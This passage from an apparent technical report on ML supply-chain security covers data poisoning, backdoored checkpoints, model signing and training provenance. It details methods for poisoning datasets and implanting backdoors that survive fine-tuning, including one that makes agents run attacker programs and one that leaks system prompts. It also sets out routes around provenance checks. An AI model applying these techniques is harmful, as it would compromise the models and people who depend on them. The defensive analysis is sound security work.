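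The attacker could also replace shard 417 after the provider has signed the list but before the job reads the file. If the platform hashes each file as the job reads it, the provenance will contain a digest that isn't on the provider's list. A verifier that compares the two lists will detect the replacement, although no build level requires this comparison. If the platform copies the provider's digests instead, the provenance will match the list but not the data. It is safer for the training code to hash each shard as it loads and stop at the first mismatch with the signed list. A job that reads the same shard several times has to repeat the check each time or keep a private copy.

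Finally, the attacker could tamper with the loader instead of the shards. The loader is the part of the training code that chooses examples and puts them in order. A malicious loader might skip every shard that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, and all the digests would still match. If the attacker changes the loader in the official repository, the provenance lists the official commit as usual. If the attacker passes a different random seed or sampling rule as an external parameter, L3 provenance has to include it, and a verifier with an expected value can reject the model. But sampling rules that the loader downloads during the run may not appear in the provenance.

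Build L3 allows the provenance to omit data shards or identify them only by an address whose contents can change. The table shows what a verifier can do in each case if the training code doesn't check the shards itself.

| Where the attacker acts | Provenance lists every shard's digest | Provenance omits the shards | Provenance lists only changeable addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the provider computes the digests | Accepts the model, but can later trace the poisoned shard | Accepts the model and cannot trace the shard | Accepts the model and learns where the data came from, but not which version |
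| Between the digests and the read | Can reject the model if the platform hashed the bytes it read | Accepts the model | Accepts the model, and may find clean data at the address if the attacker has restored it |
| In the loader's choice or order | Can reject the model only if an external parameter differs | Same | Same |

An attacker can also add a shard without replacing any. If the job reads a 1,001st shard that the provenance omits, the verifier finds 1,000 correct digests and no sign of the extra shard. The training code can prevent this by rejecting any file that isn't on the provider's list.

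### Data that changes after someone lists it

Many large datasets are lists of web addresses whose content can change. LAION-400M, for example, lists addresses and captions for about 400 million images. Publishers often leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user has to download them. Whoever controls an address at the time of download decides what the user receives. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this. It calls the attack split-view poisoning, because the people who compile the list and the people who download from it can see different data.

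An attacker can buy expired domains that host a dataset's images instead of breaking into a website. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in a similar dataset, COYO-700M. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired. Researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and returned an error message in place of the images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack.

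An attacker can poison a model by changing a very small share of its training data. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model that matches images with text. The attack made the model give a chosen image the wrong label 60% of the time.

Image hashes would expose split-view poisoning, but few datasets included them. LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, came with hashes of the addresses and captions, which don't protect the images. Two older face datasets did have image hashes, but nearly all the download tools ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets adopted integrity checks. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

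Strict checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images no longer closely matched the originals. The researchers examined a few thousand of the affected domains and found nothing malicious. People will be tempted to turn off a check that discards nearly half a dataset. A company can avoid this by hashing its own saved copy, but the digests then protect only against changes made after the download.

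Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month. The program that made them visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before the program reached it. Editors usually remove vandalism from the live page within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the malicious version. Hashing the snapshot wouldn't help, because it would already contain the malicious text when the hash was computed. Carlini and colleagues suggest visiting the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot so that it can include corrections by trusted moderators.

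### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers have often measured the percentage, which makes large models look safer because a fixed percentage of a larger dataset is more text for the attacker to supply.

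In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text per parameter. The other half, all of them at the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of data and number of poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

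The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If that training data were split into 1,000 equal shards, all 250 documents would fit in less than 0.2% of one shard.

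Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models (trained them further on a small dataset) to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

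The study tested whether models could be taught to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may take more poisoned documents to teach. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The researchers also put the poisoned documents straight into the dataset, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the people who collect and filter the text.

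The percentage of poisoned data may still matter for other kinds of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how corrupted data reduces a model's general quality on clean text, and relates that reduction to the poisoned share of the training tokens. An attacker who wants a hidden backdoor would rather avoid this damage.

### Getting poison past the crawler

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text in a website's comment section would end up in a training dataset. They replaced real comments with poisoned text in their own copies of pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

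Comments appeared on 3.4% of the pages. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the usual filters for language and quality. Together, these rates give an attacker about a 0.13% chance of poisoning any given page, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The real number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and many sites moderate what people post. Automated commenting could still reach that scale.

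Whether poison reaches a dataset also depends on its route. Graf and colleagues found that poison in automated web advertisements would not reach one, because the text that crawlers save doesn't include the advertisements' content.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

After pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text, companies usually put a language model through post-training before releasing it. This stage teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues imitated it with a short course of training, and the backdoors in their study did not hold up well. The German backdoor almost never worked afterward in the model that had learned it during pretraining.

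In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a different backdoor that did survive later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing.

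The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if the malicious command appeared at least once. For the largest model, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", which could appear naturally in a user's request. It succeeded on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read. Models trained without the poisoned data never produced the command.

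Poisoning 0.1% of the data took about 500,000 documents, so this doesn't show that 250 are enough to take over an agent. With only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run, and a run with 50,000 documents scored lower, at 0.8%, so neither number is reliable. Hu and colleagues also cite the 2025 study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but it reports the opposite.

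The evidence on model size is mixed too. In the agent experiments, larger models were more vulnerable. But when Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over a competitor, larger models kept less of the bias after fine-tuning. About 40% of it remained in a model with 65 million parameters, compared with under 15% in one with 709 million. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on human preferences switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage of post-training. These attacks and training methods differ too much to support a general rule, so a company can't assume that post-training will remove any poison that came from its web data.

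### The order of the examples

The order in which the data loader serves examples can change the effect of poisoned data, even if the data is unchanged. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with poisoned examples in different positions. The attack worked best when the examples were spread evenly through the run. It mostly failed when they all came at the beginning, because later clean training gradually removed the backdoor. When they all came at the end, 100 examples worked about as well as an even spread, but late examples had little effect if the learning rate fell steadily during the run.

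Two runs could therefore read the same shards, with the same digests, and produce one model with a working backdoor and another with almost no backdoor. But these tests all used poisoned examples, so they don't show that an attacker can plant a backdoor by reordering clean ones.

To check the order, a verifier would need the random seed and the sampling rules, which Tan and colleagues want trainers to attest. The verifier could then run the loader alone and compare its output with a log from the training job. This would take far less computation than repeating the training, and the comparison could be exact if the loader is deterministic. A match would show that the job followed the stated rules, but a person would still have to judge whether the rules were reasonable.

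### Sentry: checking data as it loads

Hashing a large dataset takes time, which gives companies a reason to check it once and then trust their own storage. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, describe a system that checks data every time a job uses it, by computing the hashes on the GPU as the data arrives. It works as follows:

1. The provider computes a digest for each example and adds all the digests together with a special kind of hash. The total comes out the same in any order.
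2. The provider signs the total.
3. As the training job loads each batch, the GPU hashes the examples again and adds the results to a running total. If the dataset combines several providers' data, each provider has a separate total.
4. After the last batch, Sentry compares the totals with the signed ones.

Training jobs usually shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole dataset. Adding the digests in this way gives the same result in any order.

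Gan and Ghodsi tested the system on 50,000 small images and about 40,000 short texts. The GPU ran the authentication steps up to 180 times as fast as a conventional system using the main processor. The whole data pipeline, which also loads and prepares the data, ran up to 27 times as fast for images and 10 times as fast for texts. With small batches, authentication took 13% of the pipeline's time for images and 5% for texts, compared with 41% and 76% on the main processor. Storing the digests made the datasets about 5% to 6.5% larger. The results are encouraging, but both datasets are tiny compared with the web text used to train a large language model.

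If the totals match, the company knows that the job received the examples the provider signed. The check covers tampering in transit from the provider, on a model-sharing hub or in the company's own storage, so Sentry could detect a replacement of shard 417. The check works only if the attacker hasn't compromised the provider or the machine that runs it.

Sentry compares the total with the signed value only after the last batch, and the model may already have learned from a poisoned example by then. The company would then have to discard the weights or return to a checkpoint from before the job started reading the dataset. The total covers the whole dataset, so a run that used only part of it, or repeated some examples, wouldn't produce the signed value. Because the total doesn't depend on the order of the examples, Sentry can't detect a malicious order.

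### C2PA credentials for datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops a standard for signed records, called Content Credentials, that show where photographs, videos and other files came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to use them for datasets. A dataset in one file can have one credential containing its hash. If the dataset has many files, a top-level record can list the address and hash of each one. Credentials usually can't be embedded in text datasets, so they go in a separate file.

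For the dataset of 1,000 shards, this record would serve the same purpose as the provider's signed list. It could also be more detailed, because C2PA recommends separate records for training, testing and evaluation data, and allows a credential for each small batch that the job reads. The guidance lists tampering with the data's order as a way to poison a model. If a trainer signed every batch with its position in the run, an auditor could reconstruct the order. But the guidance doesn't explain how to do this for millions of batches, and its sample dataset has only one video in each part.

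The guidance also overstates what its measures can do. It claims that a model trained on protected data and software can make "secure predictions", but someone could still alter the model afterwards. A valid credential shows only that the data hasn't changed since someone signed it, and a provider who unknowingly collects a poisoned web page will sign that too. The guidance suggests that statistical analysis can prove the parts of a dataset are representative. Such analysis may reveal a badly chosen test set, but 250 poisoned documents would hardly affect the statistics of a dataset with billions.

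### Filtering, review and testing

Sentry and C2PA's credentials can't detect poison that was already in the data when the provider signed it. Finding it depends on people and software that examine the content.

Most companies already filter web text, but mainly for quality. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, 5.5% of poisoned comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of ordinary ones. A filter designed to find poison would do better, but it would have to be nearly perfect. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for an attack, a filter that catches 99% of them still fails when 25,000 reach it. Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to recognise.

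*Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) also proposes a defence in which another model rewrites every document before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 2025 study, but about two-thirds of the false claims in their other poison survived. Rewriting also produces a new dataset with new digests, so the company needs provenance for the rewriting step. It also has to trust the model that did the rewriting.

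Human review is more realistic for the small datasets used in fine-tuning, and it is important there because companies often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. In one of Souly and colleagues' tests, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a language-switching backdoor a success rate above 80%, even when the dataset contained 100,000 examples. A reviewer who reads a random 1% of such a dataset would probably see no more than one or two poisoned examples. For web text, people can at least decide which sources to accept and examine the riskier ones more closely.

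Behavioural tests can find some poisoning without anyone reading the data. If an attack makes a model generally more willing to help with harmful requests, a standard safety test may reveal it. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, while the clean model scored 58.3%.

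For agents, they consider it more practical to check each action before it runs. A company can restrict what the agent can access, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These controls can stop a malicious download whatever triggered it, but they wouldn't catch a chatbot that has learned to recommend one company's products over another's.

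## Tampered base checkpoints

Many companies download a base checkpoint from a public hub such as Hugging Face and fine-tune it on their own data instead of training a language model from scratch. Fine-tuning adjusts the downloaded weights, so the finished model can keep a harmful behaviour that someone put in the checkpoint, even if the company's own code and data are clean.

In SLSA's terms, the base checkpoint is a dependency of the fine-tuning run. Some methods leave the base weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, so the released model contains an exact copy of the base checkpoint. Other methods update every weight, so the output has a different digest from the checkpoint. If the checkpoint later turns out to be harmful, the company can't find models fine-tuned this way by searching their files for the checkpoint's digest, so it needs a record of which checkpoint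 each run started from.

Suppose the company behind MyModel starts from the checkpoint goodlab/base, which contains a backdoor, and fine-tunes it on a GPU cluster that meets Build L3. The provenance correctly lists good/my-model, the settings and the cluster, and every value matches expectations. MyModel is a valid Build L3 artifact with a backdoor, because build levels don't cover dependencies.

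As with MyModel's dataset, L3 provenance may include only the checkpoint's name unless the company also passes the checkpoint's digest as a parameter. The digest identifies the checkpoint but not its origin, so evidence of its origin has to come from elsewhere.

### What a model signature covers

One form of evidence is a model signature. OpenSSF's format for these is called OMS, short for OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

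1. The publisher's signing tool hashes each file in the model, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The tool lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. The user's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

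If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights with a genuine configuration file from another version. A single signature over the manifest prevents this. The publisher can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate, or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, which leaves no long-lived key for an attacker to steal.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends OMS. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes integrity claims, which give a model's digest, from provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced it. Publishers can also sign claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. A basic OMS signature contains only an integrity claim. For goodlab/base, it would show that goodlab signed these exact files, but not how goodlab trained them.

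Provenance claims in CoSAI's scheme can also be weaker than SLSA provenance. Anyone can sign a claim about a model, and the user decides whose claims to believe. At Build L2 and above, SLSA requires the build platform to generate and sign the provenance, so the person who trained the model can't simply write it.

A signature protects a model only between signing and the user's check. CoSAI warns that an insider could alter the weights after training ends but before publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and adding another attestation at publication. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

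CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but it overstates the protection when it claims that signing means the risk of a malicious hub altering a model is "completely eliminated". The hub can still serve an altered model to anyone who doesn't check the signature, or serve an old version with a known flaw, since the old signature remains valid.

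Files that the publisher leaves out of the manifest have no protection. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata that accompany a model. Publishers often sign only the weights and treat the templates as code that others may edit. Signing every file and checking the signatures when the model runs would stop the attack, but this is rare on open hubs.

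CoSAI's maturity levels are separate from SLSA's. At the first level, publishers sign the model's files. The second links the signatures of related models, so users can trace a fine-tuned model back to its base checkpoint. The third adds detailed attestations about training, which an organisation can check automatically against its policies. In September 2025, support for signed provenance was still a future goal for the OMS software.

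### Three kinds of harmful checkpoint

A checkpoint can be harmful because someone altered it after release, because an impostor published it under a misleading name, or because its maker intended it to be harmful. The table shows the result in each case if the company runs the checks that the evidence allows.

| Kind of checkpoint | No provenance or signature | Model signature | Verified training provenance |
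|---|---|---|---|
| Altered after release | Accepted | Rejected, because the files don't match the signed manifest | Rejected, because the digest differs from the one the training platform recorded |
| Released under a misleading name | Accepted | Rejected only if the company knows who the signer should be | Rejected only if the company's expectations are for the genuine maker |
| Made harmful by its maker | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, unless someone examines the recorded inputs and finds the harm |

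Someone who alters a released checkpoint may not need to break into the hub. According to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write access could modify any of its models. A signature lets users detect such a change unless the same person can also sign as the organisation. Training provenance also covers the time between training and signing, when an insider could alter the weights and have the maker sign the altered files.

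An attacker can impersonate a model's publisher without forging anything. Suppose the attacker registers the name good-lab and publishes good-lab/base with its own valid signature. A company that mistakes good-lab for goodlab will expect that signature and accept the model. Provenance has the same weakness, because the attacker could edit the weights in a build on an L3 platform and publish accurate provenance for the result. A careful reader might notice that the build ran an editing script on goodlab/base, but a verifier configured to expect good-lab would find nothing wrong.

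SLSA classes a malicious maker as threat A, and such a maker can supply accurate evidence for a harmful checkpoint. A signature identifies who is responsible. Provenance can help outsiders find the harmful data or code if the maker has published them, but a digest doesn't show what a secret dataset contains. The same applies if an honest maker unknowingly trained the checkpoint on poisoned data.

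### PoisonGPT

In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated how a harmful model could spread under a misleading name. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, with a published technique for editing a trained model's weights. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model answered Yuri Gagarin, but it otherwise behaved much like the original.

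Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h" in EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril announced what it had done. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said it would upload the model. Huynh described it as mostly an educational example with little impact, since the model was not very powerful.

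The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%, and Huynh and Hardouin conclude that a hub could hardly screen out such models by testing them. Their conclusion is reasonable, because an attacker can choose any fact to falsify and no quiz covers them all. But the ToxiGen result is weak evidence for it, because the benchmark tests whether a model recognises hateful language, and nobody would expect a false fact about the moon to affect the score. A history quiz that asked about that fact would have exposed the edit.

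A user could have caught PoisonGPT by comparing the publisher's name with EleutherAI's, because only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under its name and the impostor had to use a different one. Comparing the files' digests with those of the official release would also have exposed the tampering. Users' software could have detected it automatically if EleutherAI had signed GPT-J-6B and the software had required EleutherAI's signature, but OMS didn't exist yet.

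Mithril presented PoisonGPT as an example of why people needed a product it was developing, which would link a model's weights to its dataset and training algorithm. Such a link would have exposed the edit, because the edited weights didn't come directly from the recorded training. Knowing the publisher was enough in this case, but the link would have been more useful if an insider at EleutherAI had edited the weights before the official release.

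Huynh and Hardouin also imagine a hostile organisation that builds a leading model with hidden backdoors and publishes it openly. Provenance would offer less protection in that case because the organisation could put the harmful examples in its official training data.

### Compressed copies of signed models

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files its maker signed. The copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. The person who makes the copy is usually not the original maker and could add a backdoor. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out that the maker's signature doesn't cover the new file, and that a signature from the person who made the copy shows only who published it.

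A user could repeat the quantisation from the signed original and compare the two files. Unlike training, quantisation can produce identical bytes each time, but small differences in the software build can change the result. The paper examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of files in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, in August 2026. None fully recorded the build environment, and the format has no field for it.

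The researchers then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories that published more details than most. The published information was enough for only one file. After the researchers added the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that affects rounding, seven of the eight matched exactly on a common type of processor. Publishers could therefore make many of these files verifiable by recording a little more information.

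A match shows that the quantised copy is faithful to the original weights, so if those weights contain a backdoor, the copy will too.

### How many models have signatures or provenance

There appears to be no published count of OMS signatures or training provenance across a public hub. The closest figure predates OMS by two years and is for signed commits, which show who changed a repository. In 2023, *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%.

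Adoption is clearer in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, where every model published since March 2025 has an OMS signature. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that users still have to arrange the signature check themselves when they download a model to run it. Sigstore has a tool that checks signatures before a model starts on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The tool covers only jobs that someone has labelled for checking.

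### Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor

A company with no evidence about its base checkpoint might hope that fine-tuning will remove any backdoor. The experiments with poisoned pretraining data gave mixed results on this. Other researchers have taken a finished, backdoored model and fine-tuned it on clean data, as a company that downloaded it would.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They implanted backdoors that made the models refuse to answer when a film review contained a trigger. They then trained the models on clean reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics, with clean reviews mixed in so that the models wouldn't forget how to classify them.

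The table shows how often each kind of backdoor worked in the two larger models. The three percentages are for the original backdoored model, the model after the first round, and the model after the second.

| Kind of backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | LLaMA3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 46%, 0%, 0% | 87%, 4%, 2% |
| Trigger chosen to work well at release | 100%, 4%, 17% | 100%, 77%, 29% |
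| Direct edit to the weights | 53%, 54%, 52% | 49%, 53%, 55% |
| Trigger designed to survive later training | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% |

Clean training removed the simplest backdoors almost completely. The direct edits survived but worked only about half the time. The backdoor designed to survive was still 99% effective in the smallest model after both rounds, so an attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it.

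Without the clean reviews in the second round, that backdoor's success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell to 81%. A company that tries to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore preserve a backdoor attached to one of them.

Cui and colleagues' backdoored Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 41% on a mathematics test after both rounds, compared with 58.9% for a clean model, although they say that their attack preserves normal accuracy. The gap almost disappeared when they reversed the order of the rounds. A company would have trouble noticing even the larger gap without a clean model for comparison.

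They also tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model as it reads an input. It flagged 99% of inputs with the trigger but also 10% of harmless ones, which could be too many false alarms for a busy service.

A backdoor can also survive training on an unrelated task. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that makes a model reveal its system prompt, the operator's hidden instructions, when the input reaches a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to classify news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean checkpoint, so an accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor.

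Some attacks depend on fine-tuning. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists a backdoor that emerges only after the user fine-tunes the model. A company that tested only the base checkpoint could miss it. In another attack, the altered checkpoint makes the fine-tuned model leak whether a particular record was in the user's training data.

The persistence experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reliably clean an untrusted checkpoint. They used small models and fairly simple harmful behaviours, so they can't show how often a backdoor would survive in a large commercial model.

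### Why inspecting the weights is not enough

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases inspection cannot reliably find a backdoor, which gives companies more reason to know where a checkpoint came from.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

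An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h*, which labels each input 1 or −1. The malicious procedure produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can quickly turn an input *x* into a similar input *x′* for which *h̃(x′)* = −*h̃(x)*. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h̃* from *h*.

There are two main results, which differ in what the examiner can see:

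| | The examiner can only query the model | The examiner can see all the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds, one based on random Fourier features and one a neural network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | Nobody can efficiently forge a digital signature | Nobody can efficiently solve certain mathematical problems, which involve lattices for the first kind and sparse PCA for the second |
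| Does the backdoor survive further training? | The attacker can build it to survive | Unknown |

The first kind of backdoor checks whether the input contains a hidden digital signature and, if it does, changes the model's answer. Nobody can produce such a signature without the attacker's key, so an examiner can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some of the attacker's inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

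The second kind is more troubling for provenance. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient test can tell the altered numbers from random ones. Accurate provenance could list the right data and training algorithm, and a complete review of both would find nothing wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove something narrower than their summary claim that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible. Their second result covers only two simple learners, not large language models, which are far more complex. Neither result shows that a backdoor can both survive further training and escape detection by someone who can read the weights. Inspection may still find cruder backdoors, but a company can't treat a clean inspection as general proof that a model has no backdoor.

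Adding random noise to each input may disrupt a backdoor even if the defender hasn't detected it. To choose the right amount of noise, the defender needs to know how much the attacker changes an input. An attacker who knows about the defence can make larger changes, and enough noise to stop those may make the model useless.

The bank could instead supply the random numbers itself and ask for proof that the training ran correctly. A SLSA verifier could similarly choose the random seed and require the provenance to show it as an external parameter. This would block the second kind of attack if the official code generated all its random numbers from that seed and the platform was trustworthy.

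Proof that a training run used the specified code and data protects a customer who chose them and only needs someone else's computers. A company that downloads a finished checkpoint has usually left those choices to the checkpoint's maker, and the proof doesn't show that the code and data were safe.

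## Changes to weights between and during training runs

A company that trains a model from scratch avoids the risk of someone else's tampered checkpoint, but it still has to protect its own checkpoints. Training a large language model takes several runs. Pretraining is usually followed by further training on selected material, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Weeks may pass between runs, and a long run may stop and restart many times.

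A SLSA build level applies to a single build. If each training run is a separate build, every run can reach Build L3, but no build level covers edits made to checkpoints while they are stored between runs.

### Comparing digests across four runs

Suppose the company behind MyModel trains its next version itself, in four runs on an L3 platform. It records the digest of the checkpoint that each run loads and the digest of the one it saves, shortened here to four characters:

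| Run | Checkpoint loaded | Checkpoint saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | None, since it starts from random weights | 3f9a |
| Further training on program code | 3f9a | 81c2 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 81c2 | d407 |
| Reinforcement learning | d407 | 5be6 |

In this case, a verifier finds that each saved checkpoint matches the one the next run loaded, and that the last checkpoint matches the released file.

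No build level requires this comparison. L3 provenance may even lack the information in the middle column, unless the company passes the digest of each loaded checkpoint as an external parameter and has the training code check it.

The digest should cover the whole checkpoint, not only the weights. The optimizer, which computes how far to move each weight, usually keeps running averages from earlier steps, and the checkpoint includes them. An attacker who alters these averages can misdirect the next updates without editing the weights themselves.

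The comparison works against some edits but not others:

| How the attacker edits the weights | Digest comparison | Expectations about permitted stages |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a checkpoint in storage between two runs | Finds a mismatch | Not needed |
| Runs a separate editing job on the company's platform | Finds nothing wrong | Can reject the extra job |
| Logs in to a live run and changes the weights in memory | Finds nothing wrong | No help, unless the provenance lists the login, as L3 requires |
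| Changes the weights inside a run before anyone hashes the output | Finds nothing wrong | No help |

An employee submits an editing job that loads checkpoint 81c2, changes some weights and saves the result as e6d0. The platform signs accurate provenance for the job. Fine-tuning then loads e6d0, and every digest in the chain matches, although the chain now has five jobs instead of four.

To reject e6d0, the verifier needs a rule that the fine-tuning run may load only a checkpoint from the official further training run. SLSA attaches expectations to package names, so the company could give each intermediate checkpoint a package name, with its own expected repository, workflow and parameters. These rules have to be specific. Companies sometimes have good reasons to change weights outside training, such as averaging several checkpoints, and a rule that permits any job that changes weights would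 also permit the employee's.

### Restarts within a run

A restart creates the same gap on a smaller scale. While the platform replaces a broken machine, the latest checkpoint sits in storage, where someone could edit it. If the company treats the restarted job as part of the same build, the provenance may contain no digest for that checkpoint, so the platform has to keep the file where nobody else can change it. If the company treats each restart as a new build, each one adds a row to the table of digests, and a run with 50 restarts needs 51 rows.

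Splitting a run can also help a dishonest trainer. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposes ways to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, describes a trainer who reports one long run as many short ones, each "initialized" where the last one ended. A trainer could then present an edited checkpoint as the start of a new run without explaining its origin. The paper proposes requiring every run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. Fine-tuning can't start from random weights, but a verifier can require the chain of digests to lead back to a run that did.

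### The output digest that a tenant reports

In SLSA, the control plane generates or verifies nearly everything in L3 provenance, but the tenant's build steps may report the output's name and digest. A malicious tenant can therefore report the digest of a file that the build never produced. SLSA lists this among its threats, offers no mitigation, and says it "is not a problem".

A build can copy an input to its output unchanged, so a build that falsely claims to have produced a file could make the claim true by fetching the file and copying it. If the platform hashed every output itself, an attacker would only have to add this copying step to get around the check.

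In SLSA's example, the genuine archive of MyPackage has the digest abcdef, and the provenance from a malicious build of evil/my-package falsely lists that archive as its output. The verifier rejects the provenance because the repository is wrong. Anyone who installs abcdef still gets the genuine archive, so the false provenance does no harm.

In the opposite case, where the official build reports the digest of an archive with a back door, letting tenants report digests gives the attacker nothing new. To make the build report that digest, the attacker has to control the build's steps, perhaps through a script that the build downloads. An attacker with that control could simply make the build produce the archive.

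Provenance shows which build produced a file and with what parameters, but not how the build produced it. For most software, people who want to know more can read the build steps or repeat the build. For a model, they want evidence that the weights came from the stated training, which provenance doesn't provide.

Ordinary training code can copy an attacker's weights into the finished model. Many training scripts load the latest checkpoint from a folder so that they can resume after a failure. If an attacker places an edited checkpoint in that folder and marks it as having completed the final step, the official script loads it, runs no further steps, and saves it as the finished model. The provenance correctly lists the repository, parameters and platform even though no training took place, and L3 allows it to omit the checkpoint that the script loaded.

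SLSA's provenance format has fields for the start and finish times, so a verifier might notice that a run expected to last three weeks ended in ten minutes. An attacker who waits until a restart near the end of the run to change the weights avoids even this check.

### Gates between runs

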